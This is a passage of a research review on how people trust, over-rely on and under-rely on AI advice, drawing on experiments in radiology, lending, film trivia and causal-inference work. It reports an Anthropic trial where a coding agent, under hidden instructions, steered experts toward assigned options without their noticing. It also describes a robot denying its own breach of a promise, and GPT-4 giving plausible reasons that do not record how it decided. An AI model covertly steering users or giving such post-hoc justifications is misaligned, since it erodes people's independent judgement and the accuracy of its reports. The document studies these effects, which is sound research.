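Researchers studying industrial automation measured trust after errors long before these studies. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992) in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could control two pumps and a heater by hand or leave them on automatic. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

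Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. With the terms for the plant's performance left out, it is roughly

T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.30 F(t−1)

where T is trust, t is the trial and F is the size of the fault, from 0 for none to 4 for the largest. The largest fault lowers trust by 0.74 × 4, or about 3 points, at once. If the fault then disappears, trust is still about 0.5 points lower on the next trial and 0.3 points lower on the one after. A real fault would also reduce the plant's output, which lowers trust further.

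The ratings may reflect more than trust. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that the instructions asked people to assess "the plant's performance", which may have tied their answers to how well the plant was running. Whether operators keep using automation also depends on more than trust. In a doctoral dissertation, Lee (1992) needed operators' trust, self-confidence and individual bias to explain between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of automatic controllers.

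Trust may not fully recover after a first error. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) measured people's trust at each intersection during drives with imperfect automation. Trust rose at first, dropped drastically when people discovered that the automation could fail, and then typically rose again, but by less than it had at the start.

When errors are common, an error also lowers trust more than a success raises it. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with help from an algorithm that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

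### The same error, three different falls

In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault of a given size takes the same amount off everyone's trust. The updating rule for the cautious and trusting loan officers allows the loss to vary. Suppose an officer thinks the system is right with probability *p*, and this belief rests on *N* cases, including any the officer started out as if they had already seen. One more case changes the belief as follows:

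fall after an error = *p* / (*N* + 1)

rise after a success = (1 − *p*) / (*N* + 1)

| Officer | *N* | Belief before | Belief after one error | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and wary | 10 | 0.60 | 0.545 | 5.5 |
| New and trusting | 10 | 0.90 | 0.818 | 8.2 |
| Experienced | 100 | 0.90 | 0.891 | 0.9 |

The two officers who start at 0.90 trust the system equally, but the new one loses about nine times as much confidence because that trust is based on so few cases. Of the two new officers, the one who starts with more trust loses more.

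The rule also suggests that it can be rational to react more strongly to errors than to successes. If a system is right 80% of the time, an error is rarer than a success and should change the officer's belief four times as much (0.8 / 0.2). In Yang and colleagues' closest comparisons, wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as correct advice. But the rule predicts that this ratio increases with reliability, and Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on how much people adjusted their trust after each trial. People therefore don't seem to follow the rule closely.

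### Which errors cost most

The table suggests that early errors should reduce trust more than late ones, but the damage may not last. Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, found that early drops in a robot's reliability reduced trust at the time, but the loss did not show up in questionnaires at the end of the run. A bank that surveyed its officers only after a year could miss an early loss of trust that led some of them to ignore good scores for months.

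Errors on easy cases are especially damaging to trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, had people look for targets with help from an automated aid. When the aid missed easy targets, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they needed it most. They may have assumed that an aid that failed at easy tasks must be worse at hard ones. That assumption is reasonable for a human colleague but less reasonable for software, because the cases it gets wrong may not be the ones people find hard.

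How much trust falls after an error also depends on the consequences. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, some people first chose the right picture and then received wrong advice. Their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. The algorithm had made the same error in both cases, so a loan officer who catches a bad score may lose too little trust in the system that produced it.

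Errors that seem unfair make people doubt a system's integrity as well as its ability. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, average trust in a virtual assistant was 1.65 points lower when it recommended an unsuitable phone plan, and 2.38 points lower when it favoured companies that had paid for placement. The studies used different versions of the questionnaire, so the comparison only suggests that unfairness reduces trust more.

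People may also blame algorithms less than humans for unfairness. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2022) found that people were less outraged by hiring discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, because they were less likely to think the algorithm was prejudiced. But a rejected applicant who feels little anger at the software could still distrust it and never want to deal with it again.

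### Does earlier trust soften the fall?

Research on employees suggests that earlier trust affects how people react to a broken promise. In *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract*, Robinson (1996) followed 125 newly hired managers for two and a half years. A psychological contract is what an employee believes the employer has promised, in writing or not. Managers who trusted their employer more at hiring reported fewer broken promises 18 months later, and lost less trust when they did report one. A trusting employee may blame a missing pay rise on a bad year instead of seeing it as proof of bad faith.

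The updating rule instead predicts that, of two people with equal experience, the one who expects more will lose more trust after a mistake, because their trust starts higher. Yang and colleagues' results support neither prediction. People's general propensity to trust automation had no significant effect on how much they adjusted their trust after each trial, although those with a higher propensity trusted the algorithm more at the end.

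The difference may come from how much room people have to interpret what happened. Yang and colleagues' participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was right, so they could usually tell whether the algorithm had been wrong. Robinson's managers had to decide for themselves whether their employer had broken a promise. Loan defaults are also ambiguous. If one in 20 borrowers at a certain score is expected to default, a single default does not show that the score was wrong. An officer who trusts the system may attribute the default to bad luck, while a sceptical colleague blames the system. Researchers could test this by giving people different initial impressions of the same system and then showing them either clear or ambiguous errors.

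### Apology and denial between people

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, 2004) studied how people can regain trust after an accusation. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. In one version, the accountant had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In another, the accountant had filed the return incorrectly on purpose to please a client, a failure of integrity. The accountant either apologised or denied responsibility.

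An apology worked better for the failure of competence, and a denial worked better for the failure of integrity. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the different conclusions people draw from a single lapse. A competent person sometimes makes mistakes, so admitting one does little damage and signals an intention to improve. But people tend to think that an honest person would not cheat even once, so they take an admission of cheating as proof of dishonesty.

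Later evidence can reverse the advantage of denial. Trust recovered better if the accountant had apologised and was later shown to be guilty, or had denied the accusation and was later shown to be innocent. A bank accused of using a discriminatory score may reassure applicants at first by denying it, but an audit of the bank's records could later prove the denial false.

### Apologies from machines

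Software can produce the words of an apology, but people may not respond as they would to a person's apology. In *"I Don't Believe You"*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) tested the 2004 findings with a robot that broke a promise to its human opponent in a competitive game. The robot framed the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity, then apologised or denied it. The 82 participants were most likely to retaliate when the robot framed the breach as one of integrity and denied it, although denial had worked best for people accused of dishonesty. The players had experienced the broken promise themselves, so they had good reason to disbelieve the denial.

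The timing of an apology can determine whether it restores trust. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had 319 people take part in a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. Apologies, promises to do better and extra reasons to trust the robot could all restore trust if the robot gave them when it next asked people to follow it, but none worked immediately after the mistake.

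Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials did worst. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) argues that research on autonomous systems needs a theory to explain its conflicting results, which could depend on factors such as when researchers measure trust, how often the system attempts a repair and how busy the user is.

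In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to compare routine, explanatory and empathic apologies from a language model chatbot. People generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they preferred the empathic one after a biased answer and had no clear preference after the chatbot had made something up. The study measured which apology people liked, so it cannot show whether any of the apologies would lead people to follow the chatbot's next answer.

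Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) instead suggest presenting errors as opportunities for the algorithm to learn. This could address a real doubt, because participants in the 2015 studies thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. However, it would be misleading for a fixed scorecard, which does not learn from a default unless someone rebuilds it.

### Repairing trust without repairing the fault

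Whether anyone should try to restore trust depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and one error lowers a new bank officer's estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 82%. The officer's estimate is now close to the truth, and an apology that raised it back to 90% would make it less accurate. If the system were right 95% of the time, the officer would have lost too much confidence, and the bank would have good reason to offer reassurance. Test results would do this better than an apology, because they would also show the officer how accurate the system is.

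Experiments on trust repair usually count a return of trust as success, whether or not the trusted party deserves it. By that measure, a guilty accountant who denies everything and is never found out has succeeded. A vendor also benefits when a bank keeps using its faulty model, while applicants bear much of the harm from the errors.

Fixing the fault gives the officer a reason to discount the old error. But if the fix changes the model substantially, the officer should discount the old successes too. An officer whose 90% estimate was based on 100 cases might treat it as if it were based on 10 after the update. The next error should then lower the estimate by 8.2 percentage points instead of 0.9.

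## How often is reliance on AI advice misplaced?

A loan officer may reject an accurate score from a system they have just seen fail, or accept an inaccurate one from a system they have never seen fail. Neither mistake has a general rate, because researchers choose how often the advice in an experiment is wrong, and that largely determines how often following it is a mistake. They can still compare how well people perform with AI, how well similar people perform alone, and how well the AI performs alone.

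### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made this comparison for 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The loan officer in the earlier example of 100 decisions also gained from the system's advice, but did no better than the system alone.

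The average conceals large differences between experiments.

| Type of experiment | Difference from the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If that person is less accurate than the AI, they must have rejected right advice more often than wrong advice. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. So for every 100 reviews, people rejected four more right answers than wrong ones. They probably accepted many of the AI's mistakes too, but they would have been more accurate if they had always agreed with it.

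The same researchers also tested people on identifying birds, with an AI that was again 73% accurate. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, advice improves accuracy most for people who are already good at the task, at least when the result is compared with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

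These experiments mostly predate current AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that the losses were disappearing. But an October update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, still found losses. The update covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

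That shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, and the agents' work was checked on just 30 papers at each stage. The data come only from peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the models studied are probably a generation or more old.

People working with an AI can do better than either the person or the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. Access to it raised people's scores by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 16 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

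### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used an experiment with professional radiologists to investigate why people fail to benefit from a good AI system. In the experiment, which Moehring described in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*), more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays. The AI, trained on roughly a quarter of a million X-rays, was more accurate than about three-quarters of the participants. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Contextual information that the AI lacked did help them.

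The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, since their assessments moved towards them. Confident predictions, particularly that a patient did not have a condition, made the radiologists more accurate, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate than they would have been without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call neglect. The radiologists also treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, and so counted some of the evidence twice.

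A simplified version of the radiologist's calculation shows how the errors work:

final odds = initial odds × *R* × *A*^*w*

*R* is how many times more likely the radiologist's own evidence is if the patient has pneumonia than if not. *A* is the same ratio for the AI's prediction, and *w* is the weight the radiologist gives that prediction. *w* should be 1 if the prediction is based on entirely new information, and 0 if it is based only on what the radiologist already saw.

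Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the initial odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia, which makes the odds 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. Suppose the radiologist gives every AI prediction a weight of 0.5.

| What the AI has picked up | *A* | Correct *w* | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
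| The same shadow | 4 | 0 | 31% | 47% |
| New evidence against pneumonia | 1/20 | 1 | 2% | 9% |

When the AI has seen only the same shadow as the radiologist, its estimate is an uncertain 31%, and taking it into account makes the radiologist's estimate worse. When the AI has found new evidence, the radiologist's estimate improves from 31% to 9%, but it should have fallen to 2%. The radiologist relies on the AI too much in the first case and too little in the second. Telling the radiologist to trust the AI more would reduce the error when the AI has new evidence but increase it when it doesn't.

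People can also neglect advice because they overrate themselves. In a related experiment, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95%. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. According to Moehring, most of this came from the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists weighed theirs about correctly and underrated the AI. Moehring's explanation is that radiologists spend years reading X-rays and learn how much their own impressions are worth.

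Both experiments gave people a probability, which is hard to combine with one's own opinion. That difficulty does not fully explain why people gave the advice too little weight, because participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) did the same with a plain recommendation.

Radiologists can also follow bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

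Some of this misplaced reliance has little to do with AI. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

### Advice that was nearly always wrong

When advice is good, it is hard to tell deference from good judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, therefore chose questions that their AI would get wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer.

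In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask an AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with its wrong answers recorded in advance. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

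| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder before every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI's answer appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
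| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. People with AI were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 without it, in the one experiment that measured confidence.

Payment made people more careful with the AI. When they had to request its answers, they did so less often (4.53 times out of six, rather than 5.27, in the experiment with reminders) and got more questions right. They also declined slightly more often in the two experiments that kept the payment rule in view. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken payment's effect on declining, but found no sign of this.

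Most of the problem remained even with financial incentives, though. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI and a financial incentive answered about 76% of questions wrongly and 16% correctly, and lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The experiments cannot show how often people are misled in ordinary use, because the advice in them was wrong nearly every time, unlike ordinary advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results cannot reflect sensible delegation because the tool was unreliable, but participants may not have known that it was. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things has some reason to believe one about a film. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The jump in confidence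 is harder to defend, because people should be somewhat suspicious of a tool that readily answers questions about obscure turtles.

### The Anthropic trial

Unlike the film questions, which had right answers, much expert work consists of choices on which competent people could differ. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who makes those choices when an expert works with an AI agent. The AI company Anthropic, their employer or sponsor, published the trial in October 2026. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

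Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand the service or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. Participants could measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or compare how farms had changed over time. They could include all members or only farms enrolled in the service, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. The recommendation was a fifth choice.

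For each of the five, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly favoured the other option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, none of the participants guessed that the agent had these instructions.

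On the four analytical choices, participants picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If participants either followed the agent or ignored it on each choice, they must have followed it about 72% of the time and matched it by chance on half of the remaining 28%, which adds up to 86%.

The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Its preference for an option raised the share choosing that option by 17 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.069, so chance remains a plausible explanation. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory rather than planned, but it suggests that the agent influenced the recommendation mainly by influencing those earlier choices.

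In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant did, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. These figures do not prove that participants were unaware of the agent's influence. People justifying a method usually give reasons for it without saying who suggested it, and some participants may have found the arguments convincing. But a manager who read only the participants' explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed.

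In a trial with 50 participants, trust in AI did not clearly predict who followed the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that neither trust nor research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. A trial this small could have detected only a strong relationship.

Because both options were defensible every time, the trial did not show that participants made mistakes. A participant who followed the agent throughout could still have produced a good analysis. The agent may have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

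Other features of the trial may have made deference more likely. The researchers had told the agent to argue for one side, and participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

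An agent without assigned preferences is not neutral either. According to KIberblick, one such agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. An analyst who accepts those options has done nothing wrong, but if 20 teams accept them, their matching results will look like independent confirmation when they may only reflect one model's tendency to pick those options.

### Why people rely too much or too little

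The simplest explanation for over-reliance is that people want to save the effort of checking advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias increased as checking became more complex. But effort cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the film experiments could have left the answer blank, which takes less work than copying one from an AI.

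Marcoccia and colleagues think the fluency of AI answers may explain why people were less likely to decline to answer and felt surer of their replies. A web search may turn up sources that disagree, which gives people reason to pause, whereas a chatbot gives one confident answer. People may then feel they know enough to reply when they otherwise wouldn't. Trust in the AI could also explain both results, and the experiments did not separate the two explanations.

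Anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one hears. KIberblick uses it to explain the Anthropic trial, where the AI agent usually spoke first. Anchoring also affects experts. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the estate agents largely denied it. Anchoring fits the trial less well where participants already had a view and dropped it, since it should have kept them close to that view. The AI agent's arguments probably mattered too.

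Time pressure ought to increase reliance on AI advice by leaving less time to check it, but people can also rely on the advice without time pressure. In experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), which Marcoccia and colleagues describe, people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate but more confident, and neither time pressure nor incentives removed the pattern.

The evidence on diffused responsibility is mixed. If an officer feels that the system shares the blame for a bad loan, they have less reason to check its score. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people relied less on an automated aid when they were accountable for accuracy. This fits the idea, but accountability could also reduce reliance by making people try harder. In the pasteurisation experiment, operators seemed to share responsibility with another person but not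 with a machine. The analysts who regarded the agent's recommendation as their own were also unlikely to be blaming it.

Under-reliance has different causes, including overconfidence, neglect and the loss of trust that follows a visible error. A person's own knowledge may affect whether they rely on AI too much or too little. Film viewers who could not remember a turtle had little to check the AI's answer against, while radiologists had their own reading of the X-ray. But the very experienced mammogram readers also had their own reading and still followed many wrong suggestions, so expertise does not reliably lead to one error or the other. Radiology Today quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray study, as saying that radiologists sometimes defer too much and sometimes discount valid findings.

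### When errors become rare

As AI systems improve, deferring to them is right more often. Marcoccia and colleagues tried three newer models, including GPT-5.5. All three often answered the film questions correctly but failed the hardest one. A person who copied the models' answers would do much better than the participants did, but would still get the hardest question wrong, possibly without warning.

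Suppose a loan officer reviews 2,000 recommendations, catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones.

| System's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Right recommendations rejected | Net effect of the review on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 200 | 80 | +120 |
| 95% | 100 | 50 | 95 | −45 |
| 99% | 20 | 10 | 99 | −89 |

The officer is equally skilled in every row, but the review helps with the weakest system and does harm with the other two. At 99% accuracy, the officer could reject no more than about one correct recommendation in 200 before the review did more harm than good.

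The table probably overstates how well the officer does, because it assumes that they go on catching half of the errors. An officer who meets one bad recommendation in 100 gets little practice at recognising them, and has good reason to doubt their own judgement when they disagree with the system. If they look less carefully as a result, they will catch fewer than half. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, if developers have already fixed the obvious ones.

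Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. With the 99% system, the officer catches 10 errors but also rejects good advice 99 times, so the review is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least about ten times as bad as rejecting good advice. That could easily be true in cancer screening, where an unnecessary rejection might mean one more scan and a missed error an untreated tumour, but it is much less likely for a small loan.

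## Can explanations, warnings or new procedures correct misplaced reliance?

As the pneumonia example showed, telling people to trust an AI more can correct some mistakes and worsen others. To improve decisions, a remedy has to help people tell right advice from wrong, or change the procedure so that decisions depend less on their ability to do so. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) described the aim as instilling the "right amount of trust", which may be less than people have now.

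### Written reasons for a recommendation

An explanation of why a scoring system rejected an applicant may help the loan officer notice that the system counted a debt the applicant has already repaid. Designers also hope that explanations will raise trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, which cannot show whether people followed the right advice.

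Trust can rise without any change in accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 loan decisions, the officer switched to the system's answer in 24 of the 30 disagreements. Suppose explanations persuade the officer to switch in all 30. The system is right in three of the six additional cases and wrong in the other three, so the officer still gets 80 decisions right. Agreement with the system rises from 94% to 100%, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust.

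A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social projects, produced a similar result. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real proposals on global health. They screened some proposals without AI help. For others, they saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, a 2023 model, either alone or with written reasons.

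Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they also saw the reasons for it. Seeing the reasons made no significant difference for objective criteria, which screeners could check against the facts. Experts were persuaded as easily as volunteers.

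The researchers judged quality by comparing the screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), screeners with AI made better decisions than those without it, but the reasons did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version, in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Screeners who were also given reasons rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but in both, the reasons increased compliance without improving quality. The panel's opinion is only a rough standard, since nobody knows which rejected projects would have succeeded.

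GPT-4 also generated its reasons as plausible text to go with its recommendation, not as a record of how it had decided. A screener who found no flaw in the reasons had therefore learned little about whether the recommendation was right.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can improve decisions in some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

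| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers scored lower than that, so they would have done better by copying every answer. Those who read its explanations scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the AI. The explanations helped them both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, which greater trust alone could not have done.

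The same researchers found a different pattern in another experiment. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave an explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a probability. The researchers originally titled the paper "The Persuasion Paradox" but dropped that title in August 2026. Their revised statistics show that the differences between the four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055).

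Whether an explanation corrects misplaced reliance probably depends on how easily people can check it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's answer. A loan officer can quickly check whether an applicant's repayments would exceed their income. Checking whether similar applicants tend to default is much harder, though that explanation may describe more accurately what the model does.

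Checking an AI's advice also takes knowledge. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) reports on a study of skin images, published in August 2026, in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) adds that explanations may have done more harm than good in some situations.

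An explanation that prompts people to disagree with an AI may not help them disagree at the right times. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant features. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

People may also prefer not to see explanations. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played lenders using an AI's predictions of default. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to override its predictions. But when their bonus depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. If a bank pays its loan officers by loan performance,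 few of them may therefore open the explanations it offers.

### Probabilities

A system can also show how sure it is, so that people know when to be careful. For this to work, the probabilities it shows have to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the loans given an 80% chance of repayment are repaid. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people act differently when the probabilities are calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people playing loan officers rated each application, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then change their rating.

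Calibration made the model's probabilities much more accurate but barely changed what people did. The link between the predictions and their decisions was about as strong with the original, overconfident model. Nizri and colleagues suspected that people misread probabilities even when the numbers are right. They used a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk, to convert a stated probability *p* into the probability people feel:

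*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

A survey of Americans gave an estimate of *γ* = 0.71. At that value, people perceive a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%, so the system has to display 90% for people to perceive 79%. When this correction was applied to calibrated predictions, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely in both experiments.

This remedy is awkward because it makes the displayed probability inaccurate. A loan officer who kept records would find that only 79 of every 100 loans marked 90% were repaid, and could reasonably conclude that the system was overconfident. Nizri and colleagues also measured how closely decisions tracked the predictions, which shows reliance but not whether the decisions were good.

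Participants' trust ratings varied little. They were lowest for a version whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, but did not differ significantly between the other four. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have helped a bank choose between those four.

### Warnings about a system's limits

A developer can warn users in advance about where a system fails, instead of attaching a number to each case. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer. Before they started, four groups saw either no examples of its predictions, confident examples, unconfident examples or both kinds. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a great deal, even though the patient's skin was the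 same.

Participants noticed this alarming information about a medical device, but it had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences such as people's propensity to trust. It had a small and inconsistent effect on how they rated individual predictions. On average, the briefings explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between those ratings and the AI's actual performance.

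The set of 15 cases a person saw explained over 30% of the variation in calibration. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. Another possible explanation is that people gave ratings of about 70 out of 100 whatever they saw. Because the sets differed in accuracy, such ratings would be close to the truth for some sets and far from it for others. The raw ratings varied much less between sets, which fits this explanation. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so it is not surprising that their ratings became no better calibrated over the 15 cases.

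A general warning also leaves users to find the individual errors themselves. A loan officer who knows that a model does badly with self-employed applicants can check those files more carefully, but still has to work out which scores are wrong. Developers could instead time their warnings, for example by triggering one when a person's estimated trust exceeds the system's estimated trustworthiness, but such warnings would depend on the accuracy of both estimates.

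### Answering before seeing the advice

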